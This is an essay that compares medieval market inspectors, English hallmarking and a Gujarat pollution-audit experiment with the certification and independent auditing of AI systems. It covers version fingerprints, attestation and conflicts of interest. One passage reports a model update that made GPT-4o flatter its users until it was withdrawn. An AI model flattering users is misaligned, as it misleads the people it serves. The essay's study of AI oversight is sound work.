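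The results can also go out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests on 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven changed between passing and failing. In the first round, four relays returned instructions to use software tools even though the customer had switched tools off, but none did in the second. All the requests came from the United States, so customers elsewhere might have received a different service.

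Some faults don't show up in a model's answers. For example, a reseller could store private conversations while serving the right model at the right price. An auditor would have to examine the reseller's systems and records to find out.

Test purchases work best alongside that kind of access. An auditor who has examined a developer's model privately can buy the public service through an ordinary account, ask both the same questions and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the auditor can use the company's records to find out why, and whether other customers were affected.

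## Seals, hallmarks and certificates

Most buyers are not present when an inspector tests goods, so they need a sign that the goods in front of them are the ones that passed. The sign must be hard to forge and hard to transfer to other goods.

### The sealed pot

Al-Shayzari recommends putting the muhtasib's seal on the pot of harisa overnight. The 'arif was to break the seal himself in the morning, and an unbroken seal was meant to show him that the meat in the pot was the meat he had seen go in the day before. It is not known how often anyone actually sealed a pot.

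The seal protected only what was in the pot. Some makers stretched the oil that went with the dish by adding fat boiled from the bones and skulls of cows and camels. Al-Shayzari gives a separate test for this, in which a drop of good oil congeals on a tile. The 'arif also had to inspect the meat closely before the pot was sealed, because some makers used beef or camel that they had boiled, dried and stored. If he missed it, the sealed pot would still contain the wrong meat.

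The 'arif broke the seal before customers bought anything, so they never saw it and had to trust that he had done his job. The mark on a silver cup, by contrast, can last for centuries.

### Building the hallmark

The English hallmark at first consisted only of the leopard's head, introduced in 1300 and taken from the royal coat of arms. A buyer who saw it could conclude that somebody had tested the piece, but if the silver later turned out to be bad, the mark did not identify who had made or approved it.

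An ordinance of 1363 required each goldsmith to strike his own mark beside the leopard's head. Officials could then trace a bad cup to a workshop, though the tester remained anonymous for another century.

The statute of 1478, which led to the assay office at Goldsmiths' Hall, made the Goldsmiths' Company liable for the misdoings of its touch warden, who supervised the assayer. The Company began striking a date letter, changed every year, only after it had become liable. According to Assay Office London, the letter identified the touch warden responsible. The Sheffield Assay Office's *The Oldest Form of Consumer Protection* says it identified the assayer. In either case, when a bad cup turned up years later, the Company could work out who had been in charge.

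The marks also had to show which standard applied. When the gold standard fell to 18 carats in 1478, the leopard's head gained a crown to distinguish new plate from old. The assay office was less careful in 1697. It marked silver of the new, higher standard with a figure of Britannia and a new lion's head, but gold, which had never had marks of its own, kept the old sterling silver marks. For the next two decades, those marks appeared only on gold.

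Tobin writes in *The Hallmark as a Hero* that for centuries only the trade and the assay offices understood hallmarks, while customers vaguely took them as a guarantee. The antiquarian Octavius Morgan was the first to publish the sequence of London date letters, in the early 1850s. The marks were therefore most useful to officials, who had the records needed to trace a piece. Without those records, a mark could be hard to identify. A fire in 1681 destroyed the London office's earliest lists of makers, and the names that went with the next set are also lost. One mark was known to scholars only as the "goose in the dotted circle" before a historian identified it as that of the silversmith John Duck.

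### Forged and transplanted marks

From 1720 to 1758 silversmiths owed a tax of sixpence an ounce on new silver sent for assay. On a 25-ounce coffee pot that came to 12 shillings and sixpence. A silversmith could instead send in a two-ounce dish, pay one shilling, cut out the hallmarks and solder them into the base of the pot. He could also take the marks from an old piece and pay nothing. *Antique Silver and the Law*, a guide for dealers from the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office, shows a coffee pot from about 1720 with marks from 1700 set into its base.

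Collectors call these pieces "duty dodgers". The silver may have been good, since the aim was to avoid the tax, but no assayer had tested it. Examining the marks would not necessarily have revealed the fraud, because they were all genuine. The signs of the fraud are mostly in the surrounding metal, which may have lines of solder, but the marks may also be too large for the object or in the wrong place for its type. Salvers usually had their marks in a row, for instance, while many coffee pots had them clustered under the base. X-rays now show the inserted patch clearly.

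Other silversmiths forged the marks. Between about 1730 and 1750, some heated a metal that melts more easily than silver, pressed it into genuine marks and used the result as a punch. These soft punches left shallow, blurred impressions. On many pieces by the silversmith Edward Feline, the maker's mark is much sharper than the rest, because he could legally own a steel punch for that one. Casting a copy of a whole fork also copied its marks, but every fork in the set then had them in exactly the same spot, unlike marks struck by hand. Forgeries made with steel punches were harder to catch. In the later twentieth century, fakes were good enough to affect the whole market for early spoons.

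Parliament eventually made forging a hallmark punishable by death, but the marks themselves also had defences against forgery. After the sterling standard returned in 1720, some goldsmiths signed with their initials and others with the first two letters of their surname. To end the confusion, a statute ordered all goldsmiths to destroy their punches and register new ones, with initials in a new style of lettering. The change was also meant to help expose counterfeits, since a forger's copies of the old marks would be out of date.

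In 1822 the London office changed its marks without telling anyone. It removed the leopard's crown and turned the sterling lion, which had faced the viewer, to look left. Historians think the office hoped to catch forgers. A forger who kept striking the crowned leopard beside the latest date letter would have given himself away, at least until he noticed the change. The change could not expose fakes of older silver, on which the crown was correct.

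### What an AI certificate has to identify

An AI auditor can guard against forgery better than the Goldsmiths could, by signing its certificates digitally. A digital signature is a code that the auditor computes from the certificate with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and changing a single word of the certificate makes the check fail. The auditor can also replace the key openly, because knowing about the change doesn't help a forger who lacks the new secret key.

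The transplanted mark is a bigger problem. A company could display a genuine certificate beside a system the auditor never tested, perhaps unintentionally, because AI systems change while their names stay the same. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the case to argue that users could not tell which version they had, and researchers could not tell whether their earlier results still applied.

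A more precise name may not solve this. OpenAI's older interface returns a code with each answer that is supposed to identify the set-up behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by repeatedly sending the same request to six model names. Even the names that included a fixed date each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Many of the differences may come from hardware or software that hardly affects the answers, but an auditor cannot tell which ones matter.

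*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested behaviour directly. A dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the same start-up pitch 5,400 times in September 2025, and again a year later with identical prompts. Only the founders' names and universities varied. Founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and €13,000 more in 2026. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single difference passed the strictest test. Facchini could not tell what OpenAI had changed, if anything, and the 2025 records do not independently confirm which model answered.

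Two changes announced in 2026 show why a certificate needs several identifiers. Since October 8, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the old name now leads to a different model. On July 1, Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter, so a certificate that identified only the weights would not have reflected the change.

European law leaves the detail open. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex 7*, a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, must give the provider's name and address, the conclusions, any conditions for validity and the data needed to identify the system. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which customers reach the system. For an online shop's customer assistant, a full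 certificate might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company and service | The shop, and the website or app where customers find the assistant |
| Model | Exact version, with a fingerprint of the weights if the developer provides one |
| Instructions | Fingerprint of the full text, of which the auditor keeps a copy |
| Filters and settings | Name, version and threshold of each filter; reasoning level |
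| Tools | Order lookup; refunds of up to £100 |
| Tests | Each claim, the version of the test, the number of trials and the result |
| Dates | When the tests ran and when the certificate expires |
| Auditor | The firm and the person who answers for the result |

The last line is modelled on the reform of 1478. A firm's name alone is like the leopard's head mark, which showed that a piece had been tested but not who had tested it.

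### Fingerprints and attestation

The fingerprints in the table are cryptographic hashes, short strings of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A company can therefore publish the fingerprint of its instructions and keep the text private. In the system described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a startup program compares the fingerprints of the model's weights and settings with a fixed list and loads the model only if they match.

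A fingerprint has two weaknesses. It shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters, since correcting a comma and deleting a safety rule both change the fingerprint. It also identifies a file on a disk, and a customer cannot see which file the deployed system is running.

Hardware attestation is meant to close that second gap. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is designed to keep out even the computer's owner. Phones use one to guard the data for fingerprint or face unlocking, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. The chip computes cryptographic hashes that identify the software it is running and signs a report of them with a key the manufacturer built in. A customer's software could then compare the report with the auditor's certificate.

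The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) works rather like the sealed pot. It runs the audit inside a protected computing environment and publishes a signed record linking cryptographic fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. Anyone who later uses the model receives evidence that their answer came from the same model that earned that score.

The evidence is only as reliable as the chip that produces it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists successful attacks on Intel's SGX, an early version of the technology, and notes that attackers can sometimes learn secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation offers no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation system. The attestation report also covers only what its designers chose to include. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) recommends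 including the filters, sampling settings and serving code as well as the model, and keeping a signed log of every change. The report would still not cover a search engine or payment service that the assistant calls over the internet.

A later survey, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not offer attestation through their ordinary model services. The hardware exists, so Ansari expects companies could add attestation within two or three years if regulators required it. A separate certificate for every answer is probably five to ten years away.

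Mathematical proofs could in principle show which model produced an answer without a special chip, but they are slow. A proof can take hundreds of seconds per question for a model with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method checks a random sample of the steps in the computation, which cuts the time to milliseconds.

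### When the instructions change the next day

Suppose an auditor certifies the shop's assistant on a Monday, with two findings. First, the assistant cannot pay a refund above £100, because the shop's payment server rejects larger ones regardless of the model's output. The auditor tried 60 times to force a larger refund and never succeeded. Second, the assistant followed the shop's refund policy in 392 of 400 test conversations.

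On Tuesday the shop adds a line to the instructions: "If a customer is upset, offer a refund at once." The fingerprint of the instructions no longer matches the certificate. The finding about the £100 limit can stand, because the payment server has not changed. The finding about the refund policy should lapse immediately, because upset customers may now get refunds that the policy does not allow, and Monday's 98% applies only to the assistant with the old instructions. If the £100 limit were only in the instructions, with no check on the server, that finding should lapse too.

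Other changes would have different effects:

| Change | £100 limit, which the server enforces | Following the refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in the instructions | Stands | Stands if a short retest passes |
| New model | Stands | Void |
| Looser filter on the assistant's replies | Stands | Retest |
| Second payment tool that bypasses the server | Void | Retest |
| New hardware, same model and settings | Stands | Stands if a short retest passes |

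*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a general method for such decisions and illustrates it with a similar invented assistant. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, each rated by how critical it is. A major change to a critical component voids the evidence, a minor one requires a retest, and a very small one requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Changes to less critical components have milder effects. Nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions, and Srivastava calls the categories illustrative defaults.

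British hallmarking law also distinguishes changes that need a new test from those that don't. An owner may add decoration to an old silver mug, but may not fit a spout that turns it into a jug, because the hallmark applied to a mug. The owner can make the jug legal by having an assay office test the spout and strike it with marks for the current year. Patches of up to five grams need no new test.

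An auditor could copy the rule for the spout by issuing a dated supplement when a company adds a tool. Copying the rule for patches would be dangerous because an edit's length is a poor guide to its importance. Five grams of bad silver can cost the buyer no more than the value of five grams of good silver, but deleting the word "not" from an assistant's instructions could reverse a safety rule. Even the spelling correction in the table therefore gets a short retest.

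The shop has an interest in calling every change minor. Under aviation's rule for software tools, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes it, a change requires new approval unless the applicant can show that it does not affect what the approval relied on. The same default would suit AI certificates. The auditor could make it less burdensome by approving some changes in advance, such as new opening hours. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the EU's AI Act similarly counts retraining as a "substantial modification" only if the original assessment did not foresee it.

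Shops that rent a model may not know that it has changed. Facchini found that companies promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before they retire a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months in cases where their own policies said six. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. The auditor should therefore rerun a short test regularly, even when the shop reports no changes.

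Customers also need to know when a finding has lapsed. The shop could leave Monday's certificate on its website for years, so the auditor should keep the current status of each finding in a public register, and the certificate should link to it. A certificate also needs an expiry date, because many harmless-looking edits can add up, and Srivastava's method does not account for that. Article 44 of the EU AI Act allows certificates to last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. Of the four models that Facchini first tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under the same name a year later.

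## Who appoints, pays and checks the inspector

A certificate is only as reliable as the inspector who issues it. He may owe his post to a patron, depend for his income on the people he inspects, or run a rival business. The historical regimes gave different people power over him:

| | Muhtasib | Guild wardens | Birmingham and Sheffield assay offices, from 1773 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | The ruler, his ministers or a judge | The guild | A board of local guardians |
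| Who paid them | The state, at least in some periods | The guild | The makers, through fees |
| Who could correct them | The ruler or the chief judge | Mostly the guild itself | The Royal Mint, which tested their samples |

### Appointed by the ruler

The caliph or one of his deputies usually appointed the muhtasib (market inspector). Under many dynasties, including the Fatimids in Egypt, a judge could give the post to anyone he chose, according to the historian Ibn Khaldun.

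Al-Shayzari tells a story about how a ruler ought to choose an inspector. Tughtakin, who ruled Damascus until 1128, offered the post to a learned man and told him to order good and forbid evil. The man replied that in that case Tughtakin should get off his silk mattress and remove his gold ring, since the Prophet had forbidden men silk and gold. Tughtakin obeyed and put him in charge of the police as well.

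Other appointments were worse. Buckley's notes to al-Shayzari mention a man in Baghdad who forged a document in the name of the prophet Daniel. In 931 the forgery helped a politician become wazir, or chief minister, and the grateful wazir made the forger muhtasib at 100 dinars a month. The forger had leverage over the wazir and soon got 200. In the next century, the jurist al-Mawardi complained that rulers were giving the post to "those who are contemptible". Chroniclers were more likely to record a scandal than a competent appointment, so these cases don't show what was typical.

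In Mamluk Cairo, men bought the post of muhtasib. The historian al-Maqrizi held it for a time from 1399. In a treatise on famine written a few years later, he blamed Egypt's troubles partly on the sale of offices, including this one. A man who had borrowed to buy his post had to recover the money from the people under him, and quickly if someone else might soon outbid him. Al-Maqrizi had lost the post to a rival, so he was not a neutral witness, but he knew from experience how people obtained it.

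Al-Shayzari forbids the muhtasib to accept money or gifts from tradesmen, and treats a gift as a bribe. The same rule applies to the muhtasib's assistants, who al-Shayzari says often cause the accusations against the muhtasib. The muhtasib often had only an assistant's word that a trader had committed an offence, so a trader could escape punishment by paying the assistant to keep quiet. Al-Shayzari wants the muhtasib to dismiss any assistant who takes a bribe or is accused of something similar. That would protect the muhtasib's reputation, but also let a dishonest trader get rid of a strict assistant by accusing him.

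It is unclear how the assistants made their living. A Fatimid letter of appointment allows the muhtasib to pay his deputies and claim the money back, probably from the treasury. He had to present each deputy in person to prove that the deputy existed. But the historian S. D. Goitein concluded from the Geniza papers that minor officials apparently had no fixed salary and lived on small payments from the people they dealt with. If he is right, the ban on gifts must have been hard to enforce, because an assistant's ordinary income and his bribes came from the same traders. In 993 an official proclamation in Egypt stated that the muhtasib's assistants "should not take anything from anybody". Buckley thinks this could refer either to bribes or to a tax they collected.

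### The 'arif with a bread shop

The muhtasib might be a judge or jurist by training and could hardly be expected to know how a dyer cheated or whether a surgeon was competent, so he relied on the 'arifs. Al-Shayzari mentions one for each of nine occupations, including butchers, perfumers, weavers and surgeons. The 'arif was also supposed to report what goods had arrived in the market and what they cost.

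The post of 'arif gave a working tradesman official power over his competitors. Buckley's notes retell a case from Fatimid Egypt in which the 'arif of the bakers owned a bread shop. He put two of the muhtasib's helpers in charge of a competitor who was selling bread more cheaply, and they fined the man.

The chief judge happened to be visiting the mosque, and the baker asked him to intervene. The judge summoned the muhtasib and reprimanded him. The muhtasib blamed the 'arif and denied any involvement himself. The judge then ordered the 'arif's dismissal and fined him the amount he had taken from his competitor.

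The baker got justice because he could appeal to someone outside the muhtasib's office, and because the judge happened to be nearby. The muhtasib's defence was probably the most worrying part. If he was telling the truth, he did not know that his own helpers had fined the baker, and he would not have found out if the baker had kept quiet.

The fine alone would not have discouraged other 'arifs. If an 'arif only has to give up what he took, he loses nothing by trying, even if the judge catches him every time. The dismissal was the real punishment, because it took away his power over the other bakers.

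Al-Shayzari's main safeguard was to choose a virtuous and trustworthy man as 'arif. A stronger rule would have let the 'arif give evidence about a rival's bread but left the decision to someone who did not sell bread.

### A guild under investigation

Guild wardens had the same conflict of interest, though in their case the whole inspectorate belonged to the trade. They knew the work well, but they also had reason to be lenient with fellow members and hard on outsiders. In 1773 Parliament investigated the best-known guild inspectorate in England, the Goldsmiths' Company's assay office in London.

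The investigation grew out of a campaign by Matthew Boulton, a manufacturer near Birmingham who wanted to make silver plate on a large scale. The nearest assay office was in Chester, 72 miles away. In 1771 he told the Earl of Shelburne, a politician and customer, that he would not expand as planned unless Birmingham got its own "Marking Hall".

Boulton complained that sending silver to Chester for assay caused delay and damage. Quickenden, in *Boulton and Fothergill Silver*, compares these complaints with the firm's letters and finds them exaggerated. One customer ordered candlesticks on June 20, 1771. The firm sent them to Chester on July 30 and sent the finished candlesticks to the customer on August 13. It blamed the lateness entirely on the assay, although 40 days had passed before it sent them to Chester. In a long correspondence with his agent there, Boulton never complained of unnecessary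 delays or damage.

Sheffield's silversmiths wanted an assay office too, and the towns presented separate petitions to the House of Commons on February 1 and 2, 1773. Boulton also gave members a printed statement of his case. He argued that sending silver to distant assay offices caused delay, damage and expense, and let rivals see new designs. According to Birmingham City Council's *Trading in silver*, a witness testified that buckle makers had to send their patterns to London, "where they are liable to and apprehend danger".

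This fear was reasonable, because buckles were fashionable goods and the London assay office belonged to the London makers' guild. A silversmith who saw a new pattern there could copy it before many of the originals had sold. But the witness described a danger of copying, which is weaker evidence than an actual case.

The Goldsmiths' Company replied on February 17, saying openly that it feared its members would lose trade. It argued that London already made enough silver for the whole country, and that the other towns had few skilled silversmiths and were unlikely to make plate more cheaply. It also said that Goldsmiths' Hall regulated the trade with integrity, and it doubted that new offices would apply the law properly.

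Boulton replied that established towns should compete on price and quality instead of relying on their privileges, according to Revolutionary Players' *Matthew Boulton and the Formation of Birmingham Assay Office*. His supplier Samuel Garbett testified that Boulton's firm had made silver plate since about 1766 and spent thousands of pounds a year on silver from him. Garbett was also Boulton's friend, and Quickenden found only one recorded order for silver plate from 1766.

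The Company's claim to integrity backfired on February 25, when merchants and manufacturers from Birmingham alleged that Goldsmiths' Hall was passing silver below the legal standard. The law required 11 ounces 2 pennyweight of pure silver in each troy pound of 12 ounces, or 92.5%. The petitioners said the Hall accepted 11 ounces, or about 91.7%. Two London refiners supported the allegation in a pamphlet.

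A second committee began to examine the country's assay offices on March 8 and upheld the charge in its report of April 29. The shortfall was small for any one buyer, about a fifth of an ounce of silver in a 25-ounce coffee pot. But Goldsmiths' Hall passed about 104,600 pounds of silver in 1772. If all of it had been short by that much, buyers would have received roughly 10,500 ounces less silver than the law required.

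The finding doesn't prove that anyone took bribes. The assayers might have been careless or allowed makers a tolerance that the law did not, and either would have benefited the Company's members.

Some of the people judging the case were also close to Boulton. Thomas Skipwith, who chaired the first committee, knew him well, and Thomas Gilbert, who chaired the second, had supported his campaign. The testimony of John Scasebrick, the assay master at Chester, is more persuasive because his office stood to lose business to Birmingham, although he was also vouching for his own tests. He said he had never received substandard silver from either town, and that silver from Boulton's firm was generally two or three pennyweight better than the standard.

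On March 12, before the second committee had finished, the first recommended that the bill go ahead. The Commons passed it on May 18, and it became law on May 28. Birmingham's office opened on August 31 with Boulton's firm as its first customer. The office was at least willing to reject work from the man who had done the most to create it. According to Revolutionary Players' *Hallmarking and the Work of Birmingham Assay Office*, Boulton was also the first to have pieces smashed and returned because they were below standard.

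### Guardians, fees and samples

Parliament made the new offices less dependent on the trade than Goldsmiths' Hall was. Sheffield Assay Office's *A Detailed History* describes how the Act named thirty local men, including an earl, as guardians of the standard. Fewer than ten were allowed to be silversmiths. The silversmiths brought knowledge of the trade but could not outvote the other guardians. The assay master took his oath before the Master of the Royal Mint and signed a £500 bond, which he could lose if he failed in his duties.

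The makers still paid for the office, through a charge on the silver they sent in. It could not make a profit. It also could not attract much business from elsewhere by being lenient, because the Act only let it mark silver made within 20 miles.

The charge was badly designed because it depended on weight, and Sheffield's makers specialised in light goods stamped from thin silver. The office could earn as little as five pence for marking more than 100 knife handles. For its first eleven years it survived by borrowing heavily from the local silversmiths whose work it tested. Nothing in the history suggests that the lenders received favours, but an assayer who had to fail a major creditor's silver would have been in an awkward position. In 1784 Parliament let the office charge for small articles by number, and its finances recovered.

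The assayers also kept some of the silver. An act of 1700–01, published by British History Online, required the assayer to swear to take "no undue Profit". He could scrape eight grains from each pound of finished plate, or about 0.14% of its weight. Half of this went into a locked container called the diet box, and the rest made up for metal lost in testing. The acts for Birmingham and Sheffield allowed the same eight grains, according to Dickens Journals Online.

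The Mint could check the assayer by testing the scrapings in the diet box, which came from silver he had passed. An assayer who let bad silver through risked leaving evidence against himself. However, a test of the mixed scrapings could miss bad silver, just as weighing coins in bulk can hide light ones. If half the plate was two pennyweight above the standard and half was two pennyweight below, the mixture would meet the standard exactly. The Mint also depended on the assayer to put honest scrapings in the box.

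Later rules separated the trade further from the regulator. In 1973 Parliament created the British Hallmarking Council to supervise the assay offices, which would appoint some of its members. An amendment recorded in Hansard (1973) barred the offices from appointing people who mainly traded in precious metals. Another, in Hansard (1973), let anyone whose goods an office had refused to mark appeal to the Council, which could order the office to mark them if the refusal was unreasonable. This appeal protects a maker from a spiteful assayer, as the chief judge protected the baker, but it would not help a customer who thought the assayer had been too lenient.

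### What an assayer could not reveal

Irish law soon dealt with the buckle makers' fear. Under the *Plate Assay Act, 1783* (Irish Statute Book), an assayer had to pay £200 and lost his office for life if he revealed the pattern or design of a piece of gold plate, even by describing it, or knowingly let anyone see the piece who had no business in the assay office. The penalty was the same for stamping gold he had not tested.

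The act included safeguards against a dishonest assayer. The punches for the marks stayed in a box with two locks, and a warden and an assayer each held one key. Two wardens and an assayer had to be present when the gold was stamped.

The assayer had to keep a maker's designs secret, but not his failures. The Irish Statute Book's *Plate Assay Act, 1783* required the guild to keep books showing who had sent in each lot of gold, its weight and the date of the test. The books also had to record how much gold failed and how far it fell short, and the guild's members had access to them.

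AI auditors need a similar distinction. A developer can reasonably forbid an auditor from revealing how it trained a model or how its filters work. But if the contract also lets the developer suppress the auditor's conclusions, a company that failed its audit can look the same as one that was never audited. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. They would let companies correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. The auditor might therefore have to remove a description of a filter, but should still be able to report that the filter failed.

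### Random auditors in Gujarat

The historical cases show how conflicts of interest can arise, but they can't show how much difference a reform would make. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a modern pollution experiment that measured this directly.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect the factory to hire someone else the next year.

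The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories over two years, and chose about half of them at random for a new system. The others kept the old one. The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements without telling the auditors in advance which ones they would check. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

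Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers had the same kind of pollution measured independently and found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors chose figures that would pass without looking too good.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

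The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Better reports evidently gave them a reason to, even though the limits had not changed.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the repeated measurements or the bonus. The auditors' work was also easier to check than most AI audits, because two engineers can measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare their figures, while two AI auditors may disagree about which questions to ask.

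### Who would audit the AI companies

AI developers currently have a lot of influence over their outside testers. Brundage and colleagues describe individual contracts, usually with secret terms, under which developers can affect what the tester examines, when it does so and what it publishes. Even a tester who takes no money may need the developer's permission to examine its next model, and so could be reluctant to offend the developer.

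They draw on financial auditing for a remedy. In the best-known failure, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. The year before, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which could inspect audit firms and punish bad work, but companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

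Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties to developers, and they want standard contracts that would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

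Re-checks alone may not be enough, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a company, which is within the price range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most basic level of audit. The auditor expects five more years of work after a favourable report and none after a critical one, so a false pass is worth $2.5 million before costs. If the oversight body re-checks one audit in ten and catches every false pass it re-checks, the penalty must exceed $25 million to make cheating unprofitable. Losing its accreditation might cost a large firm that much, but a small firm has less to lose. If someone other than the company assigned auditors at random, a false pass would not help an auditor win its next contract, and a much smaller penalty could be enough.

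The White House's current arrangement leaves this problem largely unsolved. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement is voluntary, and the companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. Neither step requires anyone to re-check the auditors' work.

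Congress is considering proposals that would give the government more control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, compares three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how they would use those powers:

| Proposal | Main provision for checking models | Consequence for the inspector's independence |
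|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | An evaluator has less to measure a company against |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | A company cannot release a model just because its own auditor is satisfied |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The company neither chooses nor employs the evaluators |

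The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the closest of these to the muhtasib's office. The government would choose the evaluators and presumably pay them, so they would not need the company's approval to keep their jobs. They could still become too friendly with the people they worked beside every day, or hope to join the company later. The government could also choose evaluators for their political loyalty. To guard against that, someone outside the regulator would need the power to re-check their findings, as the chief judge could overrule the muhtasib.

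Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Leaving out licences might allow more evaluators to start work quickly, which matters while few people have the skills. But regulators would lose a simple way to punish a dishonest evaluator, comparable to the chief judge's power to dismiss the 'arif. If companies also chose and paid their evaluators, the government or the courts would have to provide the main re-check, perhaps after a model was already in use.

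A company may still have useful ideas about its own regulation. Boulton campaigned for the office that would test his silver. He exaggerated some of his evidence, but he was right that there were grounds to suspect London's inspectors. Parliament created the local office he wanted and added guardians from outside the trade.

Copying Gujarat's reforms would be harder in AI. A central body could collect fees from developers, assign qualified auditors at random and pay them directly. But if only three auditors were qualified to examine a particular kind of system, a company would get the same one again a third of the time. The body could prevent immediate repeats, but the company could then guess its next auditor more easily. The body would also have to preserve the exact system the first auditor tested, because the company might change it before a second auditor could repeat the work.

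The people who best understand advanced AI models have often worked for the companies that build them, and may still own shares or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between a developer and an auditor. A long period would reduce the conflict of interest, but the field changes so quickly that some of the person's knowledge would be out of date by the end.

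An auditor could instead hire current experts from other AI companies to answer particular questions, much as the muhtasib used an 'arif. These experts should not decide whether a competitor passes or see more of its confidential information than they need. Auditors with no stake in either company could repeat an expert's most important tests before relying on the results.

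## Penalties, recalls and public exposure

An inspector who finds a fault needs a way to stop the seller from repeating it. The muhtasib, or market inspector, mostly punished the seller, while the English assay offices mostly dealt with the goods. Parliament added much harsher penalties for forgers.

### The whip and the cap

Al-Shayzari tells the muhtasib to be patient with first offenders, because only the prophets never sin. The muhtasib should ask the offender to repent and threaten him with punishment. Buckley's notes quote a threat that the theologian al-Ghazali thought suitable: "Stop that, or I'll break your head!" Al-Ghazali admitted that this was an exaggeration.

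If the man cheated again, the muhtasib could impose ta'zir, a discretionary punishment. Al-Shayzari wants it to suit both the offence and the person. A reprimand was enough for some people, and others needed a light flogging. For others he recommends the dirra, a whip of ox or camel hide filled with date stones, and a ride on a camel or donkey in a tall cap. The offender usually rode facing backwards. The cap, which hung at the muhtasib's booth, was made of felt and decorated with coloured cloth, shells, bells and fox and cat tails.

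Customers could learn from a parade who had cheated them, which they could not from a private beating. A parade also needed an audience. When the caliph al-Hakim paraded captured rebels in the same kind of cap, an old man called al-Abzari rode along and shouted to both sides of the street to make people look. His trained monkey sat behind the prisoner and beat him with a dirra.

The muhtasib could not try crimes for which Islamic law fixed the penalty, such as adultery. He could carry out the sentence, even a death sentence, once a higher authority had established guilt. The jurist al-Mawardi also forbade him to punish anyone on mere suspicion, although the police could act on it.

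Chroniclers recorded some of these punishments. In 970 a muhtasib in Egypt beat 21 millers and paraded them around the town. In 1024 another severely beat a group of bakers whose scales gave short weight. The chroniclers had little reason to record warnings, so these cases don't show how often a muhtasib only gave a warning.

Discretion could also go badly wrong, and the rule that punishment should fit the offence gave no protection when the ruler approved of breaking it. Ibrahim b. 'Abd Allah, a muhtasib of Damascus who died in 1015, was beating a man when the man said that each blow had landed on the head of one of the first caliphs. Ibrahim gave him 316 strokes, one for each Muslim who fought at the battle of Badr, and the man died a few days later. Al-Hakim, who ruled Damascus at the time, sent Ibrahim his thanks.

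### Smashed silver

Assay offices could smash plate that failed the test and return the pieces. This was a routine sanction that needed no trial, and the Birmingham office used it on some of Boulton's silver.

The maker kept the metal and could melt it down to try again, but he lost the work he had put into the piece. The penalty was the same for an honest mistake as for fraud. This was harsh on careless makers, but it made the sanction easy to use, because the office didn't have to prove that the maker meant to cheat. The sanction also kept the bad silver away from customers, which a fine alone would not have done.

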